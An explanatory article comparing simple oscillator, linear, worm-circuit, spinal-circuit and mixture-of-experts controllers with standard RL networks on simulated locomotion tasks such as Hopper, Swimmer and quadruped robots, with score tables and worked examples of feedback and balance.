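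The oscillators have few parameters to tune. Hopper has seven: three amplitudes, two phase shifts and the two clock speeds. The first joint's phase shift is zero by convention, and Hopper's offsets are also zero. Swimmer has three parameters, HalfCheetah and Walker2D have 19 each, and Ant has 25.

### Scores on the five tasks

Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with PPO, SAC, augmented random search and DDPG, an older relative of TD3. They used version 4 of the tasks, ten random seeds per method and one million simulation steps per training run. The table gives average returns, and its last column gives the oscillators' returns with three million steps.

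| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Random search (linear) | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3× training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Walker2D | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |

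The paper summarizes these results as performance comparable to PPO and below SAC, except on Swimmer. That is fair as an average over five tasks, but the average hides a pattern. The oscillators beat PPO on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, and lost to it on Hopper and Walker2D, the two bodies that fall over most easily. (PPO's entries for Hopper and Walker2D are identical down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

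The oscillator-driven Hopper scored 1,241, but a Hopper that stands still for the whole run gets about 1,000. If it never fell, the other 241 points came from moving forward at an average of 0.24 meters per second, which adds up to less than 2 meters over 1,000 steps. If it fell after 400 steps, it was moving at about 2.1 meters per second until then. We can't tell from the return alone whether it shuffled slowly and stayed up or hopped fast and fell. With three times the training, Hopper scored 2,056, which means it covered at least 8 meters on average, but that score was still far below SAC's.

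Raffin and colleagues also removed parts of the equation to see which mattered. With one clock speed instead of two, Hopper's score fell from 1,241 to 986, about the score for standing still. HalfCheetah scored slightly higher with one speed (2,532 against 2,400). Hopper probably needs the second speed because its one leg does different jobs on the ground and in the air, and has a different amount of time for each.

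The phase shift was essential on Swimmer, where the score fell from 356 to −82 when both joints moved in unison. The shift can be small. In the short Swimmer program that comes with the paper, the second joint follows the first by a twentieth of a cycle, about 0.08 seconds. The worm circuit in the next section produces such delays with model neurons.

### The feedback that remains

The tasks accept torques, not target angles, so something has to convert one into the other. In the program for Swimmer, Raffin and colleagues do this with a PD controller:

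torque = k_p × (target angle − joint angle) − k_d × joint speed

This line reads the actual angle and speed of every driven joint at every step, so the torques depend on the state of the body even though the sine waves ignore it. Suppose HalfCheetah's target is 1.009 radians and the joint is at 0.4, turning at 4 radians per second. With the published gains of 1.0 and 0.05, the torque is 0.609 − 0.2 = 0.409. If a disturbance has left the joint at 0.1 instead, at the same speed, the torque rises to 0.709.

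The same formula can be rearranged to look like the linear controllers of the previous section:

torque = −k_p × joint angle − k_d × joint speed + k_p × target angle

For Hopper, Raffin and colleagues set 6 of the 33 weights in the gain matrix to nonzero values by hand. The constant term b now varies with the clock. The controller reads three joint angles and three joint speeds, but not the torso's height, tilt, tilt speed, or forward or vertical velocity, so "without sensing the torso" would describe it more accurately than "open-loop".

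Joint feedback can carry a lot of information about the ground. If Hopper's foot lands early, the floor holds the leg back from its target, the error grows and the motor pushes harder. Hopper's gain k_p is 10 and its torque limit is 1, so an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) produces full torque when the joint is at rest. For larger errors, the controller mostly switches between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other.

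Raffin and colleagues acknowledge the PD controller and count it as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept target positions. That is reasonable for a robot, but in the MuJoCo comparison the neural networks had to output torques directly, while the PD controller helped the oscillators by converting their target positions into torques. They also observe that the resulting torques look periodic and suggest that extra sine waves might replace the PD controller, but they leave this for future work.

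Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, did remove all feedback, on HalfCheetah and Ant. Their controller is a fixed list of torques, one set for each of 100 steps, or 5 seconds. For HalfCheetah that comes to 600 numbers. To improve the list, the algorithm runs it once and then works backward from the last step. At each moment it calculates p, the value of a small change in the body's state, which also appeared in the explanation of bang-bang control:

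p now = effect on the reward now + A × (p one step later)

Here A describes how a change in the state carries over to the next step. The algorithm estimates A from runs with slightly altered torques, then adjusts every torque in the direction that raises the return. The algorithm needs to observe the body during training, but the finished list of torques runs without sensing the state.

Over these 100 steps, the fixed lists performed about as well as SAC across 20 seeds, even though each run started from a slightly different pose and only SAC could adapt to it. So HalfCheetah and Ant can run for at least a few seconds without even joint feedback. Eberhard and colleagues expect fixed lists to work when disturbances are small and the body isn't sensitive to small changes. Their example of a case where fixed lists fail is an upright pendulum, which Hopper's torso resembles more than Ant's does.

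*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) reports a related result on the DeepMind Control Suite. The agents sensed the body for 15 actions, then continued with actions predicted only from their earlier actions. A predictor based on LZ4, a file-compression method, did well on the cheetah and walker tasks, where good action sequences repeat.

### Sensitivity is not necessity

Raffin and colleagues tested whether a trained network ignores a sensor that the body doesn't need to move. They corrupted the first observation, which is the torso's height in every task except Swimmer, where it is the angle of the front link. They either added random noise, at one of two strengths, or fixed the value at zero or five.

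SAC's performance dropped quickly under these changes. PPO and the linear rules held up better but also lost performance. The oscillators were unaffected because they do not use that observation. SAC can run well without knowing the height of the torso: when Raffin and colleagues retrained it with noise on the first observation, it learned to ignore that input and still performed well.

Two different quantities are involved here:

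- sensitivity: how much one trained controller's actions change when an input changes
- necessity: the best return possible with the input, minus the best return possible without it

A network can be very sensitive to an input that the task doesn't require, because ordinary training gives it no reason to rely on one reliable input rather than another. One network's sensitivity therefore doesn't show which inputs the task needs. In the standard tasks every sensor is perfect, so a network that uses the height performs no worse for it.

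A corrupted torso height of 5 meters is about four times Hopper's starting height and far outside anything in training. Small changes within the usual range would better test how a network uses height in a normal stride.

Removing a sensor doesn't always remove the information it provides, because other observations may carry the same information. While Hopper's foot is flat on the ground, the tilt and the joint angles largely determine the torso's height, so a controller without the height sensor could still calculate the height and use it. The SAC experiment therefore shows that the controller can do without the sensor, but it doesn't show that the height is irrelevant.

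The direct way to test whether a controller needs an input is to retrain it without that input. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined retraining with a ranking of the inputs on a simulated A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The full controllers received nine types of sensor reading, 64 numbers in total. The ranking used integrated gradients, a method that moves all inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and averages how strongly the actions respond to each one along the way.

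Joint angles, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80 percent of the measured importance. Yu and colleagues then trained new controllers on only the top-ranked inputs for each skill. These controllers reached 99 percent of the full controllers' score on a combined performance measure for trotting, 94 percent for bounding, and 95 percent for getting up after a fall. Controllers that received only the five low-ranked types of input trotted at 12 percent of the normal speed and bounded at 6 percent.

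In this case the sensitivity ranking predicted fairly well which inputs the robot needed. The controllers with fewer inputs also trained from a selected set of starting poses, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing inputs. Getting up was a partial exception. Training on the low-ranked inputs succeeded much less often, but a controller from a successful run performed about as well as the others. A sensitivity ranking is a quick way to choose which inputs to remove, but retraining is needed to confirm the choice.

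Yu and colleagues also gave their controllers a clock signal, the sine and cosine of the time within the stride. In a separate analysis, the clock accounted for 28 percent of the total importance of the inputs in trotting and 38 percent in bounding, more than any type of sensor reading. Without it, the robot failed to learn a cyclic gait. The clock had the most influence when feet were about to land or leave the ground, and foot contact ranked low in importance. A clock can replace a contact sensor when steps come at regular times, as they do on flat ground. The standard Hopper and HalfCheetah tasks do not provide a clock.

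### Pushes and balance

Raffin and colleagues also pushed the bodies with a force of 5 newtons in random directions, about 50 times per run. This was the only test that reduced the oscillators' scores. The oscillators cannot react to a leaning torso, because their clock runs at the same speed and the joints follow the same targets however the body moves.

It is still possible for a body to stay upright under such a controller, if the mechanics happen to shrink small errors. Engineers describe this by comparing the error at one landing with the error at the next:

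next error = λ × current error

If λ is 0.8, a tilt error shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten hops, although nothing measures the tilt. If λ is 1.2, an error of 0.01 radians grows past Hopper's limit of 0.2 radians in 17 hops. A real body has several such numbers, one for each independent way of deviating from the cycle, and all of them must have a magnitude below 1. The formula holds only for small errors, so even a stable cycle can fail after a hard push.

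The standard tasks barely test whether balance is passive. All runs begin in nearly the same pose and no outside forces disturb the robot, so a schedule with λ slightly above 1 could collect reward for much of the 8 seconds. The oscillators' scores therefore show that Hopper and Walker2D can make some progress without measuring the torso, but not that balance is passive. The gap to SAC on Hopper (1,241 or 2,056 against 4,039) suggests that fast hopping benefits from sensing the torso. One could settle the question by tilting the torso slightly at one landing and measuring λ from the tilt at the following ones.

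### From simulation to an elastic quadruped

Raffin and colleagues then moved to a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints and a spring between each motor and its part of the leg. They trained SAC and the oscillators in a simulation that included the springs but not the motor dynamics. Both methods had a million steps and produced target angles 60 times per second, so neither had an advantage from the PD controller. SAC received the joint angles and speeds. The reward was forward distance over 5 seconds.

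| Controller | Simulated speed (m/s) | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 |

SAC lost 95 percent of its speed on the real robot, and the oscillators lost about 35 percent. According to Raffin and colleagues, 0.36 meters per second was the fastest walk recorded for this robot.

The oscillators' advantage came at least partly from their smoothness, so it doesn't show that feedback makes a robot worse. SAC's commands changed very rapidly from one step to the next, which worked in a simulation without motor dynamics but not on real motors. A sine wave with a limited frequency can't produce such commands. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated physics during training or penalizing jerky commands. Testing SAC with those remedies, or with a filter on its output, would show how much of the failure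 was due to jerkiness.

Feedback and oscillators can also work together. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2022) trained a controller in *CPG-RL* that adjusts the amplitude and frequency of oscillators while the robot moves, and transferred it from simulation to a real A1 robot. A similar transfer test is now possible for at least one of the benchmark bodies, since *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical version of the Gymnasium Ant.

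### Measuring the control done by the body

If a controller that barely senses anything can walk, the body and the ground must be doing part of the work. Researchers call this morphological computation or mechanical intelligence. One common measure of it, MC_W, compares two predictions of the body's next state. The first uses only the current action, and the second uses the action and the current state. Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, define it as

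MC_W = average of log₂ [ p(next state | state, action) / p(next state | action) ]

MC_W is measured in bits. Suppose a hypothetical body has two equally likely states, foot up and foot down. If the action alone determines the next state, MC_W is 0 because knowing the current state adds no information. If the foot alternates regardless of the action, MC_W is 1 bit because the current state determines the next one.

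*Morphological Computation Increases From Lower- to Higher-Level of Biological Motor Control Hierarchy* gives a more physical example, a swinging rod. MC_W was low while a sine-wave signal drove the rod and high after the signal stopped and the rod swung freely.

The driven rod also shows a problem with using MC_W on the oscillators. MC_W measures how much the current state adds to the action in predicting the next state, not how much of the balancing the body does. A periodic action signal tracks where the body is in its cycle, so the action already predicts the next state well and MC_W is low. An oscillator-driven Hopper in a steady rhythm could therefore get a low value even though its controller never reads the torso and the mechanics keep it upright.

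*Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory* (Patterson, 2026) proposes measuring instead how much the body's state reveals about an outside force once the action is known. A body that scores high responds to a push before the controller acts. Patterson trained PPO controllers for six versions of a simulated Go2, another four-legged robot, and calculated both measures. The versions differed in the springs between motor and leg and in the inertia of the motor's rotor. In the table, tracking error is how far the robot's velocity was from the commanded one.

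| Spring stiffness | Rotor inertia | Tracking error | Information about pushes | MC_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rigid, no spring | 1× | 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.211 |
| 70 | 1× | 0.154 | 0.128 | 0.438 |
| 300 | 1× | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.358 |
| 300 | 5× | 0.203 | 0.067 | 0.300 |
| 300 | 8.3× | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.303 |
| 70 | 10× | 0.205 | 0.044 | 0.273 |

The two measures lead to different conclusions about what makes a body helpful. The rigid leg and the softest spring with a light rotor tracked equally well and carried nearly the same information about pushes, but MC_W was twice as high for the spring. Across the six designs, tracking got worse roughly as the information about pushes fell, while MC_W had no clear relation to tracking. Patterson calls the full-robot results preliminary and wants many more seeds, and with only six designs the pattern could easily change.

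Neither measure gives a share of the work in percent. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Imitation Learning*, get one by asking how much of a learned controller's effort a set of springs could take over. They recorded joint angles and torques from 4,096 simulated Go2 robots and split each torque in two:

total torque = f(joint angle) + motor torque

The function f describes a spring whose torque depends only on the angle of its joint. For each type of joint, the algorithm chooses the f that minimizes the power the motor must deliver. The springs could supply up to 95 percent of the mechanical power on flat ground and 13 percent on rough ground. On flat ground, each stride repeats the last, so a joint needs nearly the same torque whenever it passes through the same angle. On rough ground, the required torque depends on where the foot lands, and a fixed spring can't adjust to that.

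The 95 percent figure describes a gait that suits springs, because Ma and colleagues continued training the controller with a penalty on the energy that the motors still had to supply. With an ordinary controller, the motors would probably have to supply a larger share. The figure also measures power rather than control. Keeping a robot upright may take only small, well-timed torques, so the remaining 5 percent of the power could include most of the corrections that prevent a fall.

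## A worm's motor circuit in the Swimmer: coordination along a chain of joints

A chain of links swims by sending a bend from one end to the other, so each joint has to repeat the movement of the joint ahead of it after a short delay. The oscillators of Raffin and colleagues store this delay as a fixed number. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control* (Bhattasali, Zador and Engel, 2022) describes a controller modeled on a worm's motor circuit, which obtains the delay from sensing instead.

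### How the worm swims

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm with 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between them. Its body bends alternately toward its back and its belly, and the bends travel from head to tail. *Distributed rhythm generators underlie Caenorhabditis elegans forward locomotion* (Fouad, Teng and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the wiring. The B-type motor neurons, which the worm needs to move forward, sense how the body curves and make the muscles farther back bend it the same way. The D-type neurons inhibit muscle on the opposite side so that it doesn't resist the bend. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* reviews experiments in which researchers forced part of a worm to bend and saw motor neurons and muscle become active just behind the bend.

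Each part of the body therefore copies the bend in front of it after a delay, because muscles take time to bend the body against the fluid. These delays add up to a traveling wave.

### The equations of one module

Bhattasali, Zador and Engel used the six-link Swimmer from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has five driven joints. They replaced its target-reaching task with forward swimming. The reward rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at a target speed and stays at 1 for higher speeds, so the highest possible return over 1,000 steps is 1,000.

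The controller has one module per joint. Lachi and Shilova, in *Macrocircuits*, a teaching notebook, print the code. Let qᵢ be the angle of joint i as a fraction of its maximum, positive when the joint bends toward the back. The "back bend" is q when q is positive and 0 otherwise, and the "belly bend" is −q when q is negative and 0 otherwise. The function clip cuts its input off at 0 and 1. For every joint behind the first:

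- back neuronᵢ = clip(p × back bendᵢ₋₁)
- belly neuronᵢ = clip(p × belly bendᵢ₋₁)
- back muscleᵢ = clip(s × back neuronᵢ − c × belly neuronᵢ)
- belly muscleᵢ = clip(s × belly neuronᵢ − c × back neuronᵢ)
- torqueᵢ = back muscleᵢ − belly muscleᵢ

Here p is the weight on the sensed bend, s the excitation of muscle on the same side, and c the inhibition of muscle on the opposite side. The first joint has no joint ahead of it, so a clock drives its neurons through a fourth weight, o. The clock excites the back neuron for 30 steps, then the belly neuron for 30 steps. All five modules share these four weights, and each starts at size 1.

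The table traces a bend through the first two modules with the weights at their starting size. The angles of joint 1 are invented, based on the assumption that the joint turns at a constant speed under constant torque, roughly as it would in a thick fluid.

| Step | Torque 1 | Angle of joint 1 | Back neuron 2 | Belly neuron 2 | Torque 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
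| 15 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | +1 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 30 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 45 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 54 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

At step 24, joint 1 has bent 0.3 toward the back, so the back neuron of joint 2 is at 0.3 and its belly neuron is at 0. The back muscle is clip(0.3 − 0) = 0.3, the belly muscle is clip(0 − 0.3) = 0, and torque 2 is +0.3. Torque 1 is positive from step 0 to step 30, and torque 2 from step 15 to step 45. Joint 2 lags joint 1 by a quarter of a cycle even though no equation contains a delay. The lag is the time joint 1 takes to turn, so in the simulator it depends on the body and the fluid.

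With every weight at size 1, the whole circuit reduces to two lines:

- torque₁ = +1 for 30 steps, then −1 for 30 steps
- torqueᵢ = qᵢ₋₁ for the other four joints

This controller is a linear rule, like the ones that make Hopper hop, with a clock added. It receives 23 observations (5 joint angles and 18 velocities), so a full gain matrix would have 5 × 23 = 115 entries. Here only four entries are nonzero, and all four are equal. The controller ignores the velocities and the angle of the last joint.

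The reduction also shows that the opposite-side inhibition has no effect on straight swimming. A joint can't bend both ways at once, so only one of its follower's two neurons is ever active, and the inhibition acts on a muscle that is already at zero. The inhibition would matter if the code's optional steering signal excited one side of the head while the clock drove the other. Inhibition does more in the living worm. Fouad and colleagues note that worms without D-type neurons can still move but don't bend by the normal amount, and *Inhibition Underlies Fast Undulatory Locomotion in Caenorhabditis elegans* links inhibition to fast undulation.

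### Four parameters against 73,226

Bhattasali, Zador and Engel compared the circuit with standard networks that had between 74 and 73,226 parameters. They trained with PPO, DDPG and evolution strategies (a relative of augmented random search), using ten random seeds for each comparison. The four-parameter circuit reached about the same final performance as the large network and learned much faster.

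The faster learning is expected because the circuit already sends a wave down the body with its starting weights, and training only has to adjust it. The standard network has to learn the wave from scratch, but it isn't slow by the field's standards. In one PPO run in the notebook, a network with two layers of 256 units reached an average return of 214 after 20,000 steps, 490 after 40,000 and 929 after 200,000.

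The published total of 73,226 parameters also implies that the standard network had no clock input. A network with 23 inputs, two layers of 256 units and five outputs has 73,221 weights and constants, and five more parameters for the exploration noise account for the rest. A clock input would have added another 256. The standard network therefore had to produce its rhythm from the state of the body, while the worm circuit was given one.

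The count of four weights covers only the controller. During training, PPO also uses a second network to estimate future reward, and in the notebook this network has two layers of 256 units. Evolution strategies don't need such a network, so the comparison with that algorithm is the cleanest test of whether four weights are enough.

The worm circuit swam with large waves, like a worm, and the standard network swam with small ones, like a tadpole. The reward somewhat favors small waves because it depends on the head's forward speed and stops rising at the target speed. Moving the head steadily at 0.1 meters per second, the target in the notebook, gives a reward of 1 per step. Alternating between 0.05 and 0.15 covers the same distance but gives an average of 0.75. A small difference in return between the two controllers may therefore reflect how much the head swings, and is weak evidence of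 which body gets farther.

### Transfer to longer and shorter bodies

Because all modules share the same four weights, one can fit the circuit to a body with any number of joints by adding or removing modules. Bhattasali, Zador and Engel changed the number of modules without retraining, and the body still swam. The circuit worked better on longer bodies than on shorter ones.

A standard network with 23 inputs and 5 outputs can't run on a 12-link Swimmer, which has 47 observations and 11 actions.

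Part of the transfer comes from how the code scales the joint angles. The maximum angle of each joint is 360 degrees divided by the number of links, which is 60 degrees for six links and 30 degrees for twelve. The circuit receives angles as fractions of this maximum, so a joint at half its range produces the same signal on either body. Without that scaling, the bends of a long body would produce smaller signals, and the wave would probably fade on its way to the tail.

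The transfer is good evidence that the rule "follow the joint ahead" describes something general about swimming with a chain of joints. Few explanations of learned controllers could pass this test, since most refer to units of one particular network.

### What happened without the constraints

The circuit differs from a standard network in several ways, so Bhattasali, Zador and Engel removed the differences separately. Giving every connection its own weight raised the number of parameters from 4 to 30. The sparse circuit didn't learn to swim without the sign constraints, which keep excitatory weights positive and inhibitory weights negative.

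They then trained a dense network with hidden layers of 12, 10 and 10 units, matching the layer sizes of the worm circuit. The 12 units represent the two sides of each of the five joints and the two sides of the clock, and the other two layers represent ten neurons and ten muscles. A dense network has 12 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 220 connections between these layers, of which the worm circuit uses 30. The dense network's connections could take either sign during training.

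The equations suggest why. Each B-type neuron in the sparse circuit has a single input weight. If that weight is negative, the neuron's output is always zero, and a small change to the weight leaves it at zero, which gives the learning algorithm no information about which way to adjust the weight. With random starting signs, half of these neurons would be inactive on average, and every joint behind an inactive neuron would lose its signal. A unit in a dense network has ten or more inputs, so if one weight has the wrong sign, another connection can usually carry the signal.

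In the notebook's version of the code, switching off the constraints also makes the starting signs random, so the failure might come from the random signs alone. Starting with the correct signs and letting them change during training would show whether removing the constraints causes the failure by itself.

Bhattasali, Zador and Engel relate the result to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large network learns well because it happens to contain a small subnetwork with suitable starting weights. On this view, evolution has already found such a subnetwork for the worm, while a standard network needs many parameters to have a good chance of containing one. If so, the size of a trained network reflects what made training easy more than how complicated the finished behavior is. The Hopper controllers that Guenter and Sideris pruned from large networks to small ones are consistent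 with this.

### A hypothesis about standard networks

Every weight in the worm circuit has a name and a known effect, unlike the 73,226 parameters. But people named the weights before training, which adjusted four numbers and could not change what they meant. The circuit is therefore a questionable example of an interpretable learned controller, because its explanation was complete before any learning took place.

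It also doesn't carry over to the standard network, which had no clock, received 18 velocities that the circuit doesn't use, and learned a different style of swimming. The network may still use the worm's rule in some form. One could check by calculating its gain matrix in the states it visits and seeing whether each torque depends mainly on the angle of the joint ahead.

Locking joint 2 straight while the body swims would be a sharper test. In the worm circuit, the torque at joint 3 then drops to zero, and the joints behind it respond only to bending caused by the water. If a standard network keeps driving joint 3, it coordinates the chain in some other way. The comparison would be fairest if both controllers had the clock or neither did.

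Fouad and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on living worms, which didn't behave like the circuit. When they used light to paralyze the front third of the body, the tail kept undulating, often faster than before. When they blocked the neck instead, the head and tail could undulate at two different frequencies at once. The worm must have more than one source of rhythm, so a single rhythm generator in the head is a simplification of the animal too. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) describes the respective roles of rhythm-generating circuits and sensory feedback as still not fully understood.

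Real worms change their frequency continuously with the resistance of their surroundings, but the worm circuit's clock is fixed, so nothing the Swimmer senses can change it. *Neuro-Modulating Architecture Priors (NMAP) for Context-Dependent Reconfiguration of Locomotory Circuits* (2026) trained the circuit in water with patches of "land", where the fluid was 50 times as viscous. The circuit learned one compromise gait for both. An extended version, in which a recurrent network adjusts the clock and the strength of each joint, swam with fast waves in water and slower, larger ones on land.

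The comparison isn't entirely fair to the original circuit, because the extended version was also trained with a penalty for using the wrong gait. The researchers removed parts one at a time and found that the most important was a training term that pushes the controller toward two distinct modes. The added network was probably necessary, but that term contributed a lot to producing two clean gaits.

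### When do joints need explicit coupling?

In the worm circuit, each joint gets its timing from its neighbor. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked in *To Coordinate or Not to Coordinate?* whether a body with many limbs needs such links between them. They simulated a swimmer with eight soft arms around a rigid center. Each arm has one motorized hinge at its base and nine springy hinges without motors. They used PPO to train three kinds of controller to swim at commanded velocities in three dimensions. An episode counted as a success if the swimmer's average velocity over the last two seconds was within 0.012 meters per second of the command.

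| Controller | What the network sets | Timing of the arms | Successes in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coordinated | strength of each arm, one shared frequency | all in unison | 169 |
| Coordinated | strength of each arm, one shared frequency | each arm an eighth of a cycle from its neighbor | 117 |
| Direct | eight torques | left to the network | 28 |

The name "non-coordinated" is misleading because a single oscillator drives all eight arms in full synchrony, and one network that senses the whole body sets their strengths. The coordinated version links its oscillators, but Chen and colleagues point out that the oscillators start in the intended pattern and nothing disturbs them, so the links have nothing to correct. The experiment therefore compares two fixed timing patterns, and the strength of coupling did not affect the result. On this body, moving the arms in unison beat one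 particular rotating pattern.

It is still a useful comparison with the oscillator-driven Swimmer, which failed to swim forward when its joints moved in unison. The likely reason for the difference is that an arm attached to a central body can push water by itself, whereas a Swimmer joint's contribution to thrust depends on what its neighbors are doing. When all eight arms stroke together, their sideways forces largely cancel, and the network can steer by making some strokes stronger. Each arm is still a chain that has to bend in sequence, but its springy hinges follow the driven one with a delay, so their mechanics set the timing.

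Even a chain of joints may not need a prescribed order. *Robust undulatory locomotion through neuromechanical adjustments in a dissipative medium* (2025) models a slender body whose oscillators are linked without any built-in direction of travel. Each oscillator shifts its timing according to the mechanical load it senses, and a coherent wave emerges. So the joints need information about each other, but they can get it through the body and the fluid as well as through direct connections.

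The direct controller's low score suggests that a built-in rhythm helps a great deal on this body. The score may also be low because the direct controller held each torque for 20 milliseconds, while the oscillators updated theirs every 2, and because it had to discover a rhythm within the same training budget. The standard network did so without trouble on the five-joint Swimmer.

### From the worm to four legs

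A four-legged animal can't coordinate its legs by having each joint copy the one ahead, because the legs change their relative timing as the animal speeds up. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the A1 robot with a circuit based on the spinal cord of mammals. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram for a mammal, so each unit in the model represents a whole population of neurons.

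Each leg has two such populations, one for flexing and one for extending, which inhibit each other so that they alternate. Excitatory links between legs make them move together, and inhibitory links make them alternate. A command signal changes the strength of some of these links, which shifts the gait from walk to trot to bound. Sensors in the legs can also advance or delay the rhythm, which the Swimmer's clock didn't allow.

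The approach carried over in tests by Bhattasali and colleagues, who again used ten seeds. On flat ground the circuit scored slightly below a standard network with 79,372 parameters. On bumpy ground it matched the network, and at the higher speed it reached that level about 8 million steps sooner. The finished circuit has 92 adjustable parameters, but it had 708 during training because each weight was a sum of several separate numbers. It learned better that way, which again suggests that extra parameters can help training even when they don't change what the circuit can compute.

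The returns did not reflect large differences in gait. Of three standard networks trained to walk on flat ground, one walked well, one limped and one shuffled along the floor. The circuit's gaits were much more alike across seeds. On the physical robot, the circuit walked in most trials, while the standard network fell immediately. Training had varied foot friction but included none of the heavier randomization that usually prepares a controller for real hardware.

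The circuit mostly explains coordination that its designers built into it. Bhattasali and colleagues tuned the links between the legs by hand until the gaits were right, then froze those links. Training adjusted only how the sensors affect the rhythm and how the rhythm moves the joints. The researchers also froze the command signal, because otherwise training usually produced a bounding gait even when the task was to move slowly. The walking gait therefore came from the frozen circuit, and the reward alone would not have produced it.

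*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, November 2026), a sequel, provides a better test because it damages the circuit and compares the result with animals. The team built a simulated rat with 38 driven degrees of freedom, 31 of which the circuit controls. The quadruped circuit did far worse on this body. It needed extra layers for sensing and for turning the rhythm into movements, including ones that let joints in the same leg move at different times. With these layers, and after training by augmented random search, the circuit earned returns comparable to or higher than those of standard networks, which moved in unnatural poses.

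The circuit's returns also depended on how it controlled the joints. They were lowest when it set torques directly and highest when it controlled pairs of opposing, spring-like muscles. Some of the success comes from feedback outside the network, as with the PD controller used with the sine waves.

In mice, removing two classes of spinal neuron, V0v and V0d, leaves bounding as the only coordinated gait. When Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues silenced the corresponding units in a simulated rat at a speed where it normally trots, it bounded too. Silencing another class, V3, left the trot intact, so not just any damage changes the gait. When they gradually weakened the V0 units, the trot persisted until about 35 percent of the units' activity remained, and by about 10 percent the rat was bounding. Biologists could test this prediction in animals.

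Earlier models of the isolated spinal circuit had already shown this kind of change, and the links between the legs were frozen in the rat as well. The new finding is that the effect persists when the circuit has to move a body and respond to its sensors. It also doesn't depend on finely tuned links, since the trot remained the dominant gait after random changes with a standard deviation of half of each link's strength. The learned layers are less certain, and Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues describe them as plausible solutions rather than unique ones.

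## Balance in the Hopper read from a few linear rules

*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) fixes much less before training than the worm circuit, whose weights were named in advance. Its controller has eight linear rules and uses one at each step. A single rule of this kind can be enough to make Hopper hop. Training determines what each rule does and when it applies. The paper lists the main terms of all eight rules for a trained Hopper, so a reader can follow how it responds when the torso tilts.

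### A router and eight experts

SMoSE is a mixture of experts, which means a set of simple controllers (the experts) and a router that chooses between them. The router is linear too. At each step it calculates one score per expert:

score of expert m = Θₘ · observation

The expert with the highest score then sets all three torques with its own gain matrix:

torques = θₘ · observation

The other seven experts have no effect on that step. The router switches between two experts where their scores are equal, which is a flat boundary in the space of observations. It therefore divides that space into at most eight regions, with one linear rule in each. A ReLU network similarly applies one linear rule per region, but it has far more regions.

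SAC trains the router and the experts together from the start. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but the finished controller doesn't need it. Picking a single expert is an abrupt step that gives the algorithm little information about how to improve the others. The scores therefore first pass through a softmax, which turns them into preferences that add up to 1. Each preference depends on every score, so training keeps adjusting all the router's weights.

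A router trained this way can settle on a few experts and ignore the rest. To prevent this, Vincze and colleagues added two penalties of the form

½ × (standard deviation of the experts' workloads / average workload)²

which are zero when all eight experts do equal work.

The paper gives 672 parameters for Hopper. That total is consistent with every rule having constant terms and each expert having a second set of weights for its exploration noise. Dropping the noise weights from the finished controller would leave 96 parameters in the router and 36 in each of the eight experts, or 384 in total. Only 132 of these, the router's and one expert's, determine the torques at any given step.

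### Scores

Vincze and colleagues trained ten controllers per task for a million steps each and tested each controller in 100 runs. They compared SMoSE with SAC networks of three sizes. The small network has about as many parameters as SMoSE uses in one step, the medium one about as many as SMoSE has in total, and the large one around 70,000 parameters. The last column shows results from Raffin and colleagues, who trained a single linear rule by random search on the same version of the tasks, also with ten seeds and a million steps.

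| Task | SMoSE | SAC, small | SAC, medium | SAC, large | One linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,076 | 3,224 | 2,636 | 2,538 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 59 | 72 | 69 | 267 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 7,214 | 8,992 | 11,810 | 2,195 |
| Walker2D | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,021 | 4,358 | 444 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,163 | 4,894 | 5,255 | 1,241 |

On Hopper, both smaller networks beat the mixture. The single linear rule came within 280 points of it, less than the spread of 446 that the paper reports for SMoSE. Vincze and colleagues also varied the number of experts, and Hopper's score rose from 2,358 with three, the fewest they tried, to 3,329 with 32. A run with one expert would show whether Hopper benefits from a router at all.

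The mixture did much better than the single rule on the larger bodies. Some of that gap comes from the training method, because random search usually needs more steps than SAC. Mania and colleagues' best linear rule scored 11,389 on an older version of Walker2D.

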